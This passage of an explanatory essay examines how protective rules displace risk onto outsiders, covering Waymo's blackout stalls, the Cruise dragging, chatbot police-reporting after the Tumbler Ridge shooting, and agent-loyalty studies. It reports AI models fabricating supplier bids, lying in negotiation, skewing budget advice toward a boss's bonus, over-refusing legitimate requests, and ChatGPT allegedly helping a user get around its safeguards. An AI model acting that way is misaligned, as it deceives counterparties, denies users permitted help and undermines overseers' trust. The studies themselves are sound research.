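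At the March hearing, the city's emergency management director, Mary Ellen Carroll, said her colleagues had become "a default roadside assistance" for the cars, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, accepted full responsibility for the communication failures. He said Waymo did not immediately cancel trips and pause the service because its protocol is to get riders safely to their destinations. That protocol is a second protective constraint, and it probably kept more cars on the streets while requests piled up.

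By August 2023, the city's fire department had already logged about 50 written reports that year of driverless cars interfering with its work, according to the City & County of San Francisco's *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023). In June 2025, during another emergency, dispatchers called Waymo's hotline five times but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

### Why a harmless check blocked the roads

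Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune that the cars' software did not seem to have failed. He called it an "operational management failure", because the company couldn't help so many cars at once. Waymo has about 70 remote assistants, according to The Voice of San Francisco, but it hasn't published how many requests they received or how fast they answered. How the problem develops can still be illustrated with assumed numbers.

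Suppose cars send 30 requests a minute and remote workers can answer 20. The backlog grows by 10 a minute, so 600 requests are waiting after an hour. If the workers take requests in order, a car that asks at that point waits 600 ÷ 20 = 30 minutes. At 19 requests a minute, the workers would keep up, and a typical wait would be about a minute or less.

A backlog also outlasts the surge that caused it. If requests then fall to 10 a minute, the workers need another hour to clear the backlog of 600. This may partly explain why the city received most of its reports between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended its service.

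The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a waiting car doesn't send new ones. Suppose instead that each moving car sends a request every 20 minutes. Workers who answer 20 a minute can then keep 400 cars moving, however large the fleet is:

| Cars in the blackout | Requests a minute if all were moving | Cars waiting once the queue settles | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
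| 200 | 10 | Almost none | Very short |
| 800 | 40 | 400 | 20 minutes |
| 1,600 | 80 | 1,200 | 60 minutes |

Once the fleet has 400 cars, each car the company adds leaves one more car standing still. A trial with 200 cars would have revealed no problem, even though the same rule would have stopped three quarters of a fleet of 1,600.

A large fleet can normally manage with few remote workers because its cars need help at different times, but in a blackout they all need it at once. Waymo says the checks worked in smaller outages and that it is now adapting them to its current scale. The effect on outsiders also grows faster than the number of stopped cars. Drivers can get around one stopped robotaxi, but Mission Local (2025) reported groups of as many as five at some corners.

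The stopped cars affected other people through shared resources. They took up road space that ambulances and buses needed, and Waymo told the supervisors that the surge in requests that had left cars stopped also delayed answers on the first responders' hotline. Dispatchers trying to clear a street were therefore kept on hold.

### When a car moved instead of stopping

A rule that makes a car move out of the way can also hurt someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

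Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate. The firm's report, published in January 2024, includes a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which found that the car's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. Cruise had programmed the car to leave the traffic lane after that kind of crash. Exponent also concluded that an attentive human driver would have realised that something had happened and would not have driven on without checking.

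Pulling over after a minor crash protects passengers and other drivers, since someone might run into a car that stays in the lane. Only the woman's injuries from being dragged count as displacement. The rule may still have been good on average, and a single crash can't show how many collisions the rule prevented.

Cruise recalled 950 cars in November 2023 and changed their software so that they would stay stopped after more kinds of crash. This lowers the risk of a car dragging someone but leaves more stationary cars in traffic.

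Quinn Emanuel also found that Cruise failed to tell regulators clearly about the dragging. Employees tried to show regulators a video, in some cases over a poor internet connection, and did not point out what happened after the car first stopped. An auditor who relied on the company's first public account would have recorded the collision but not the injury that the pull-over rule caused.

### Dividing risk between passengers and others

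Long before the power cut, researchers asked whether a car should protect its passengers at other people's expense. In *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan reported six online surveys with 1,928 participants in the United States. In one, 76% thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. But participants preferred to buy a car that protected its passengers, and they were much less willing to buy a driverless car if the government required it to minimise total deaths.

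Bonnefon and colleagues warned that such a requirement could therefore lead to more deaths if it delayed the adoption of cars that crash less often than human drivers. This is the wider-use route in reverse, because the rule protects outsiders but makes the product harder to sell.

The surveys measured what people said about imaginary crashes whose outcomes were certain, which is weak evidence of what they would buy. The evidence is even weaker for robotaxis, because riders don't own the car. Waymo now provides more than half a million rides a week, and its customers don't seem to demand a promise that the car will put them first.

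*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad et al., 2018) used similar dilemmas to collect about 40 million decisions from people around the world. Respondents strongly preferred to save more lives, and to save people over animals, as the German ethics commission's rule also requires. Their preference for saving pedestrians over passengers was among the weakest measured. A car company can't learn much from this about how to split the risk, and an opinion poll would not settle what is fair.

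Later work moved from rare dilemmas to the small risks in everyday driving. A car continually chooses a trajectory, meaning a path and a speed, and each choice gives somebody a little more room and somebody else a little less. Take a car passing a cyclist while a truck approaches in the other lane. These invented figures are expected serious injuries per ten million passes:

| Path | Cyclists | Passengers | Total |
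|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the cyclist | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| In the middle | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Close to the truck | 1 | 9 | 10 |

A planner that counts only passenger injuries will pass close to the cyclist, while one that minimises total injuries will take the middle path. Compared with the middle path, passing close prevents 2 passenger injuries and adds 5 among cyclists, a displacement rate of 2.5. This shift can occur even when nobody faces a choice between two certain deaths, and no single crash would reveal it.

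Maximilian Geisslinger, Franziska Poszler and Markus Lienkamp (2023) built a planner of this kind in *An ethical trajectory planning algorithm for autonomous vehicles* and analysed it in 2,000 simulated scenarios. For each possible trajectory, the planner estimates every road user's risk by multiplying the probability of a collision by the expected harm. It then weighs several principles, including keeping total risk low, giving priority to whoever is worst off and treating people equally, and it sets a maximum acceptable risk. The work shows that engineers can state explicitly how risk is divided. It doesn't show how cars on the road divide it, and the estimates of probability and harm could be wrong in ways that favour one group.

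### Waymo's safety record

Still, there is strong evidence that robotaxis make the roads safer overall, for outsiders as well as riders. In November 2026, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reported the company's latest figures, which cover more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths.

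On its safety data page, Waymo breaks the injury crashes down by type. The benchmark is the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas:

| Injury crashes | Human benchmark | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| With pedestrians | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| With cyclists | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| With motorcyclists | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Front-to-rear, between vehicles | 169 | 88 | 48% |

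Pedestrian injuries fell more than other injuries, so a large shift of risk from passengers to pedestrians is unlikely. If the cars protected their passengers by endangering people on foot, pedestrian injuries should have fallen less. The division of risk could still be unfair, since a different planner might have prevented even more pedestrian injuries.

Waymo's cars have about half as many front-to-rear crashes as human drivers would have had. This is a smaller reduction than for other crash types, where the reductions are very large, and front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. One reason may be that cautious cars brake when the driver behind doesn't expect it. Another may be that even a perfect driver can't avoid being hit from behind at a red light. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so its totals can't separate these explanations.

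Police never hear about many human crashes, so Waymo raises the benchmark's human injury figure by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without that adjustment, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, also told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so results from older miles may not apply to the cars on the road today.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crashed less often than human drivers. Over about 50 million miles, it found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, a reduction of 68%, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent* (2026). ABC7 San Francisco's *Study finds lower crash rate for Waymo vehicles in San Francisco* (2026) gives reductions of 76% in Phoenix and 71% in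 Los Angeles, but only 35% in San Francisco. Waymo reports a 90% reduction in San Francisco, but that figure covers injury crashes, and the institute probably counted a wider set.

All these figures use human drivers as the baseline, but an audit of the confirmation check would need to use Waymo's own cars running without the check. Robotaxis could prevent hundreds of injuries and still have a rule that delays ambulances for no good reason.

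### Costs that crash counts leave out

Waymo's comparison includes a crash only if something hit the Waymo car itself, which is sound because police data on human drivers work the same way. But the comparison leaves out crashes in which a driver swerves around a stalled robotaxi and hits someone else. One San Francisco resident told Fortune that during the power cut, his Uber driver had to swerve through five Waymos to pick him up.

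Crash data also omit delays, including a patient's 40 extra minutes waiting for an ambulance, the time passengers lost on blocked buses, and the time firefighters spent moving cars and dispatchers spent on hold. Most of these harms are small, and 841 fewer injury crashes, Waymo's estimate of its total benefit, would outweigh a great many late buses. The exception is a large emergency. Koopman worries that in an earthquake, thousands of stationary robotaxis could block the roads just as many people need rescuing. Ordinary driving data, however extensive, would not reveal that risk in advance.

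Companies hold the relevant data, which is part of the difficulty. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that Waymo first refused to tell regulators publicly how many cars had stalled, citing trade secrets. It released the number three weeks later. When SFMTA filed its comments, the city still had no access to the location and duration of each stop, which it needs to work out which stops mattered.

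Near misses don't appear in crash counts either. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways. Three of them had entered a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had tried to get around police cars that were slowing traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly driven into construction zones where people were working. Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets but kept operating on city streets.

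The freeway ban is consistent with the 82% figure because the human benchmark excludes freeways. The ban also shows that a company can have an excellent crash record while a regulator reasonably worries about a group its cars have not yet hit, in this case road workers.

### Whether more decisive cars move the risk back

After the power cut, Waymo added an alert for sudden increases in requests for help at dark traffic signals, and a way to mark a region as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. Chinmay Jain, a product director at the company, told the supervisors that during a regional outage the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" at dark lights (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). Waymo says the cars drive more decisively as a result.

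This should help the people stuck behind the cars. But if the check prevented any collisions, dropping it puts some risk back on the riders and anyone crossing the junction. The size of that risk depends on how often a remote worker would have caught a mistake. Suppose the workers catch one dangerous mistake in every 1,000 requests, and one in 20 of those mistakes would have injured someone. Skipping 20,000 checks would then cause one injury on average. If the workers almost always approve what the car was going to do, skipping the checks adds almost no risk.

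The change may also improve the cars' own decisions. A car that knows the power is out across the district has good evidence that the signal is dead, and less reason to suspect that its camera has missed a red light. Where the information removes real uncertainty, outsiders gain and nobody in the junction loses. Risk shifts back to people in the junction only when a car is still unsure and goes anyway.

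The freeway incidents show that a car can be too willing to proceed, but they are not evidence about this update, since they involved construction zones and a police traffic break rather than dark signals. Similar incursions led to restrictions in May. Waymo could answer much of the question about dark signals by publishing how often its remote workers told a waiting car not to go.

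## Chatbot privacy and people threatened by a user

People tell chatbots things they might tell nobody else, partly because they expect the conversation to stay private. If a user describes a plan to attack someone, that privacy protects the user and may leave the intended victim in danger. The victim never accepted that risk and usually doesn't know that a company has information about the threat.

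AI companies don't promise complete confidentiality, but they typically keep conversations from the police unless they judge the danger serious enough. The protected parties are the users, most of whom mean no harm, and the third parties are the people a user might attack. An attack counts as displacement only if a report would have prevented it. Withholding reports is a risk transformation because it reduces the risk to users' privacy but increases the risk to other people's safety, so any displacement rate would depend on how someone weighed privacy against lives.

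### The Tumbler Ridge shooting

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged Jesse Van Rootselaar's ChatGPT account for conversations involving gun violence. About a dozen employees reviewed the posts, according to *Closing the Reporting Gap* (Van Dort, 2026). OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, wrote in a letter to Canada's AI minister that OpenAI had not identified "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a report.

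Van Rootselaar also used a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but discovered this account only after her name became public. On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar, 18, shot dead eight people in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia, and then killed herself. Six of the victims died at the town's secondary school. The attack injured another 27 people.

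OpenAI has acknowledged the ban, the decision not to contact police and the second account. About eight months passed between the ban and the shooting, which exposes a weakness in any test that requires an imminent threat. The user could have been dangerous in June even if the reviewers were right that no attack was imminent. Banning a user without reporting them can also leave the company knowing less about them, because they may continue under an account that nobody is watching.

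In her letter of 26 February, O'Leary says that OpenAI had since loosened its criteria and would refer the June 2025 account to police if it discovered it today. She dates the work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so at least some of it probably came before the attack. Global News asked when the changes took effect but got no answer. If they took effect before 10 February, OpenAI could have used them to reassess accounts it had already banned. The AI minister, Evan Solomon, later asked for a similar review of every message OpenAI had flagged in the past year (Osman 2026, *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons*).

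### What the lawsuits allege

Witnesses to the shooting announced 30 new lawsuits against OpenAI in early September 2026. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed the company for walking away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The province filed its own suit in California on 21 September, alleging that OpenAI's reviewers recommended telling the RCMP, Canada's national police, and that the company's leadership refused. "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy," the filing reads. None of these allegations had been proven or tested in court, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* (2026).

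If the allegation about the reviewers is true, OpenAI had a warning, but telling the police might not have stopped the attack. That depends on what officers could lawfully have done in June 2025 with a report of disturbing conversations.

OpenAI first argued that the cases belonged in British Columbia, because they involve the province's police, mental health treatment and firearms regulation. On 18 November it asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that the company argued, among other things, that it had no duty to warn police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games.

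*U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (Owen, 2026) reports that in early December, US district judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI had fought to keep secret. The order concerns access to records and doesn't settle whether OpenAI owed anyone a warning.

Those records matter because privacy may be only part of the problem. According to Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT logs secret*, Mother Jones reported in September that ChatGPT had advised Van Rootselaar on how to get around its safeguards and obtain information about violent scenarios. Kitson (2026) describes a similar claim in *OpenAI faces lawsuit after Tumbler Ridge shooter uses ChatGPT for tactical advice*. *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California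 lawsuits* (The News International, 2026) reports that the judge called the chatbot's exchanges with Van Rootselaar a central issue and said that Van Rootselaar had identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties.

If ChatGPT did give such advice, any resulting harm came from the product, not from its privacy rule. An auditor would need to compare events with two baselines: what would have happened if OpenAI had called the police, to measure the effect of confidentiality, and what would have happened if ChatGPT had refused to help, to measure the effect of the advice.

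### The therapist's duty to protect

Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a responsibility similar to a psychotherapist's, because ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. The duty he means comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, a 1976 California Supreme Court decision.

In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but the psychologist could easily have worked out that she was Tatiana Tarasoff. At the psychologist's request, the campus police detained Poddar, but they released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and about two months later Poddar killed her.

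The court ruled that therapists must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim if they conclude, or should have concluded by the standards of their profession, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police or taking other steps. California's legislature later limited liability to cases where the patient has communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim. Therapists can now meet the duty by making reasonable efforts to tell both the victim and the police.

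One of the dissenting judges, William Clark, predicted that the ruling would increase violence, because patients would avoid treatment or hide their intentions. Griffin Edwards tested this in *Doing Their Duty* (2014) by comparing US states, which adopted such laws at different times and in different forms. He estimated that laws requiring therapists to warn raised homicides by 5%.

The study gives some reason to take Clark's worry seriously, but its estimate of a 5% rise in homicides is probably too large. Patients in therapy commit only a small share of homicides, so their behaviour would have to change greatly to raise the total that much. States that adopted the laws may also have differed in other ways that affected homicide. The study provides stronger evidence that the benefits of a duty to warn are hard to detect in crime statistics than that such laws increase homicides.

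The laws may also have led to more warnings than the court asked for. *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality* (1984), a survey of therapists by Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch, found that many believed they had to warn the victim, although the court had required only reasonable care. A company facing lawsuits might simplify its duty in the same way and report every doubtful case.

#### Comparing a therapist with a chatbot company

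OpenAI replies to Stacey that neither the company nor ChatGPT is a "licensed psychotherapist" under California law. That may win the case, but it doesn't show that the comparison with therapists is a bad guide to what companies should do. Like a therapist, a chatbot company may be the only one to hear of a plan to harm someone, and the intended victim then depends on its decision to speak.

A therapist knows the patient's name, can ask follow-up questions and may have months of sessions to draw on, whereas a company's reviewers see text from someone whose identity they may not have checked and who could be writing fiction. A therapist also hears about threats in the course of treating a few dozen people, while a company has to search the conversations of all its users to find them.

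The comparison therefore only weakly supports scanning every conversation, but it is much stronger once trained staff have read an account and must decide what to do about it, as happened in June 2025. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that OpenAI, in a lawsuit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, says it could not have known what the attacker planned. That defence is harder to make about an account its own employees had reviewed and banned.

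The comparison with therapists also leaves out that a chatbot might help a user plan an attack, which therapists don't normally do, or might encourage the user's grievance by taking the user's side. Either could make the company's responsibility greater.

### The arithmetic of screening

Attackers are so rare that even a very accurate test mostly flags innocent people. Suppose a chatbot has 1.2 billion users, about as many as ChatGPT, and 120 of them are planning an attack. An automated test catches 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else:

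- Attackers flagged: 120 × 0.99 ≈ 119
- Innocent users flagged: 1,199,999,880 × 0.001 ≈ 1.2 million

Only about one in 10,000 flagged users is planning an attack, because there are ten million innocent users for every attacker. A test this accurate would work very well for diagnosing a common disease.

The company can raise the threshold, so that the test flags only the most alarming conversations. Suppose a strict test catches 70% of attackers and wrongly flags one innocent user in 100,000. The company can also have people review the flags. Suppose reviewers pass on 90% of the real attackers they see and dismiss 99% of the false alarms. If the company reported everyone left at the end of the process, the results would be:

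| Process | Attackers reported | Attackers missed | Innocent users reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose test | 119 | 1 | 1,200,000 |
| Loose test and human review | 107 | 13 | 12,000 |
| Strict test | 84 | 36 | 12,000 |
| Strict test and human review | 76 | 44 | 120 |

With the strict test and human review, about 39% of reports are correct, but 44 attackers go unreported, so protecting users' privacy may leave their victims at risk. Human review helps more here than a stricter threshold. The two middle processes report the same number of innocent people, but the one with review catches 23 more attackers. At ten minutes a case, reviewing 1.2 million flags would take 200,000 hours, or about 100 people working for a year, which a large company could afford.

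Real reviewers would probably do worse than this. They read the same text as the software, so they may make the same mistakes. The innocent users whom a strict test still flags are also the ones who sound most like attackers. The table also assumes the company tests each user once. If it ran the loose test every month and the errors were independent, there would be about 14 million false alarms a year.

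#### How many false reports are worth one true one

Whether the looser test is worth using depends on what a report achieves. If police stop a fraction q of the attackers reported to them, and preventing one attack is as important as avoiding N false reports, then reporting does more good than harm as long as

innocent users reported ÷ attackers reported < q × N

Suppose police stop half of the attackers and N is 1,000, which gives a limit of 500. The loose test with human review produces about 112 false reports for each true one, well within the limit. A better comparison is between the loose and strict tests, both with review. Switching from strict to loose adds reports on 31 attackers and 11,880 innocent people, or about 380 false reports for each additional attacker, which is still under the limit. If police stopped only a third of the attackers, however, the limit would fall to 333 and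 the switch would no longer be worthwhile.

Reasonable people will disagree about N. The case for more reporting depends just as much on q, a fact about policing that companies and governments could investigate.

#### Who bears the cost of false reports

A false report mostly harms the user who is reported. It may lead to an embarrassing conversation with an officer, or to armed police at the door and a night in a cell. Some of the users most at risk of being falsely reported are people who need to talk. Someone with obsessive-compulsive disorder, for example, may have unwanted violent thoughts that horrify them and that they have no intention of acting on.

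Reports have already had serious consequences for users, though it isn't clear that any of the reports were false alarms. *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026) describes the arrest of a Brazilian farmer who had allegedly spent two months talking to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking the police. OpenAI passed information to the FBI, which forwarded it to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic bracelet and a ban on approaching his son. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The report may have saved the boy's life, but if the man wasn't planning to kill him, he lost nearly two months of freedom because of an incomplete record of a conversation.

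Anthropic, like OpenAI, has reported a user to the police. A woman in Florida faces a felony charge after telling the company's chatbot about violent ideas, according to *Anthropic Reports User to the Police* (Wilkins, 2026).

False reports also affect people who never used the chatbot. If each takes 20 hours of police work, 12,000 of them use 240,000 hours that officers could have spent on other threats. A rule that requires more reports to protect potential victims can therefore shift harm onto the victims of other crimes through the shared-resource route.

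### The argument over reporting

Privacy advocates object to the scanning of conversations as well as to the reports. To find a few dangerous users, a company has to scan everyone else's conversations, and once it has a system for this, governments may want to use it for other purposes. Legal scholars worry about reverse searches, in which police ask a company to find everyone who typed a certain thing instead of asking about a named suspect. A post from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society (Stanford CIS, 2026) summarises law professor Paul Ohm's argument that US law probably doesn't authorise such searches and that they likely violate the Constitution. The post also argues that the Stored Communications Act requires police to get a warrant for users' prompts and a model's replies.

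It is uncertain how well that law protects chatbot users. Judge Corley rejected OpenAI's claim that federal communications privacy law applied to Van Rootselaar's accounts, though other courts may disagree. A warrant requirement also does little to protect a user if the company chooses to send the conversation to the police.

The other worry is that users will stop asking for help. This could hurt third parties too, since a person who talks about violent thoughts may be persuaded to see a doctor. It would also make screening less effective. If half of the 120 attackers in the example learned to avoid the subject or moved to a chatbot that nobody monitors, the strict test and review would catch about 38 of them instead of 76, with just as many false reports. Soon after the shooting, the law professor Michael Geist argued in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (Geist, 2026) that companies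 should be more transparent about their practices rather than report more users.

Victims' families and governments answer that people can't protect themselves against a threat they haven't heard about. In the Tumbler Ridge case, they can also argue that Van Rootselaar had already lost much of her privacy when OpenAI's staff read her conversations. Telling the police would have exposed her to more serious consequences, but it would not have required the company to search anyone else's account.

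That seems right, and it narrows the disagreement. Someone can oppose more scanning and still think that a company should report a credible threat its employees have already found. People can still disagree about how certain the employees must be, and about how many other users would hold back if they knew about the reports. Edwards's study gives reason to worry about the second point, but people may not treat a chatbot as they treat a therapist. A company could learn more by checking whether users in distress talk less openly after news coverage of a police referral, compared with users in places where the story got little attention.

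### Current policy and proposed laws

According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026), automated systems flag conversations and trained staff assess them in context. Staff may then ban the user, dismiss the flag or pass the case on for deeper investigation. The company notifies police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. A user doesn't have to state the target, means and timing of an attack for the company to make a report.

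OpenAI's criteria are broader than the duty of a therapist in California, who is liable only if there is an identifiable victim. But they still require the threat to be imminent, so a plan many months from being carried out might not meet them.

The company said earlier that it was not referring self-harm cases to police, citing the "uniquely private nature" of ChatGPT conversations, according to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed 'Dangerous'*. Treating these cases differently from threats to others makes sense if the purpose of a report is to protect people who have no say in the user's decision.

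OpenAI made more than 200 referrals between July and September 2026, or about one for every six million users. At that pace it would make about 800 a year. If only 120 users a year were planning attacks, at least 85% of the referrals would be about people who weren't. The true number of planned attacks is unknown and could be much higher, since it includes stalking and family violence. OpenAI says the referrals are disrupting violent plots, but as Rijo points out, it doesn't say how many led to arrests or charges.

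Reports about child sexual abuse are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports to the US clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. US law requires companies to report this material when they find it. A similar legal duty for threats would probably produce many more mistakes, because a threat has to be interpreted, while an illegal image can often be identified by matching it against a database.

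Van Dort argues for a legal framework for reporting serious online threats. In February, Canada's justice minister, Sean Fraser, threatened new legislation unless OpenAI quickly changed its approach, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*. If the families win in California, courts could create a duty without new legislation.

In October, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would give less detail about past mass attacks and would be able to end a chat with someone who keeps fixating on hurting another person. The company also promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. It hasn't committed to publishing how many referrals it makes in each country or how many accounts it bans. To judge the policy, an outsider would need to know how many users the staff reviewed, how many they reported, what the police found, and how many of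 the people the staff decided not to report later hurt someone.

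## Assistants and agents that take their user's side

Loyalty to a user includes keeping their conversations private and, when an agent negotiates for them, holding out for their terms. Suppose a woman asks an agent to sell her car for $15,000 and tells it in confidence that she would accept $12,000. If a buyer asks for her lowest price, a chatbot trained to help whoever is talking to it might answer, which could cost her up to $3,000. A rule against answering protects the seller, but the buyer, who is the third party, may pay more.

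### Keeping secrets and holding a position

The car sale comes from *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?*, which introduced a test called PrincipalBench in June 2026. The test contains 75 conversations of several turns each. A second language model plays the other party and presses the agent for information or concessions. PrincipalBench distinguishes six kinds of failure:

| Failure | Example |
|---|---|
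| Leakage | The agent tells the buyer the seller's minimum price |
| Capitulation | The agent accepts too little when the buyer threatens to walk away |
| Posture | The agent hints that the seller is keen to sell |
| Authoring | The agent writes an advertisement that gives away the minimum |
| Moderation | The agent names a witness whose identity is confidential |
| Sanity | The agent refuses to summarise the seller's own notes for her |

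The last category stops a model from scoring well by refusing everything. Of the 13 models tested, nine failed less than 20% of the time on average, and three failed between 54% and 75% of the time. Those three leaked information in only 3% of conversations but refused legitimate requests in 67%. The nine better models leaked information in 12% and refused legitimate requests in 14%.

Detailed loyalty instructions and extra training both tended to reduce one of these problems while worsening the other. The study concludes that the tradeoff is a structural limit. That may be too strong, because the training experiments used small models and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had no failures in a single run with one set of instructions. A company that makes its agent more discreet should still check whether the agent has also become less useful to its own users.

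Bojie Li, who wrote the study with Noah Shi, works for Pine AI, which sells agents that negotiate bills and cancel subscriptions. That commercial interest is a reason to look at what PrincipalBench leaves out. It scores an agent's failures towards its principal, and the only harm to other people it counts is a breach of their confidentiality. An agent could invent a rival offer of $14,000 to get the buyer to pay more and still get a perfect score.

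The gap would be fairly easy to fill because PrincipalBench already runs each conversation with and without loyalty instructions, which is most of what a paired test needs. Researchers would only have to record what the other party paid and whether the agent lied to it.

Anthropic trained Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, then found that this training had contributed to dishonesty. It left the training out of Opus 4.8, which was more honest but easier to scam and worse at negotiating. The finding doesn't establish who the model was dishonest with, but in a negotiation it would often be the other side.

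### Transfers and real losses

If an agent gets its user $500 off the price of a car, the seller loses the $500 that the buyer saves, so the displacement rate is 1. Economists call this a transfer, because money changes hands but nothing is destroyed. A rate of 1 would be alarming for most constraints, but here it is just the result of bargaining over a price.

Some ways of winning a negotiation destroy value. Suppose the buyer's agent falsely claims that this model of car has a faulty gearbox. The seller pays a mechanic $120 to inspect it, still can't rule out the fault, and takes $500 off the price. The lie has cost the seller $620 and wasted the mechanic's time.

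An agent can also get what its user wants by flooding a booking line with calls. Suppose it phones a restaurant every minute for two hours until a table comes free. The user gains a table worth $30 to them, and the diner who would otherwise have had it loses the same amount. The restaurant also loses two hours of staff time, worth $40.

| How the agent wins | User gains | Others lose | Net loss | Displacement rate |
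|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest bargaining | $500 | $500 | $0 | 1 |
| A false claim about the gearbox | $500 | $620 | $120 | 1.24 |
| Flooding the booking line | $30 | $70 | $40 | 2.33 |

When all gains and losses are measured in dollars, the part of the rate above 1 is waste. The table assumes that the user would have gained nothing without the agent. If a buyer could have haggled $300 off alone, an honest agent saves them only another $200, and the seller loses only that $200 because of the agent.

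Even an honest agent can also cause waste by refusing to compromise. If the seller would accept $12,000 and the buyer would pay $12,500, a sale makes them $500 better off in total. If their agents hold out for better terms until the sale collapses, the buyer and seller both lose, though each agent was supposed to protect one of them.

An AI agent has already made money by deception, though only in a simulation. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 set a record in a test of running a vending machine business, but fabricated supplier bids, broke truces and ignored refunds in the process. A company that looked only at the profit would have judged the result excellent.

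### Assistants that favour the boss

Loyalty to one person can also hurt the organisation that both the person and the assistant work for. In *Loyalty Capture*, So and Imas (2026) tested eight models from different companies in 5,757 trials. Each model advised a fictional company on how much of a budget to spend, for example $75,000 on a research project. The chief executive would receive a $250,000 bonus if the company's operating income reached $9.8 million. In half the trials the company was on course to reach the target, and in the other half it was $30,000 short, so cutting the project would secure the bonus.

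The instructions told every model to be objective. They differed mainly in two sentences, which made the model accountable to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. When the bonus was at stake, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1% of the budget, compared with 3.5% for those reporting to the board and 4.3% for those reporting to the auditor. When the decision concerned equipment whose cost didn't affect the bonus, So and Imas found no such increase.

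The reporting line therefore accounts for about 4 points, though the evidence is moderate. The gap between the chief executive and the auditor could be chance (p = 0.065), while the gap between the chief executive and the other two combined is more convincing (p = 0.027). A follow-up with four models gives better support. They cut an extra 12.2 points when the bonus went to their own supervisor, but only 4.2 when it went to another executive. Five of the eight models in the original experiment clearly cut more for the chief executive's bonus, while Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not.

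A second follow-up told the models how much future value the company would give up by cutting the project. When that value was $175,000, cutting the project would save the company $75,000 now but lose it $100,000 overall. That is a real loss, whereas the bonus is a transfer from the company to its chief executive. The gap between models reporting to the chief executive and those reporting to the auditor persisted in trials where the value was at least $175,000, but loyalty may not be the best description of it. Models reporting to the chief executive hardly reacted to the bonus (0.9 points), while those reporting to the auditor cut 6.9 points less when it was at stake. After seeing that one model's results were strongly in the opposite direction, So and Imas left it out. Including it reduces the gap from 7.8 points to 4.2.

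They tested several extra instructions on models reporting to the chief executive. Telling the model that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence its advice cut the effect by 81%, from 9.7 points to 1.9. Asking it to identify any conflicts before making a recommendation cut the effect by about 25%, but that estimate is uncertain enough that the true reduction could be zero. Asking it to consider all stakeholders made almost no difference, so a company that relies on a general reminder to be fair to everyone may see little reduction in the effect.

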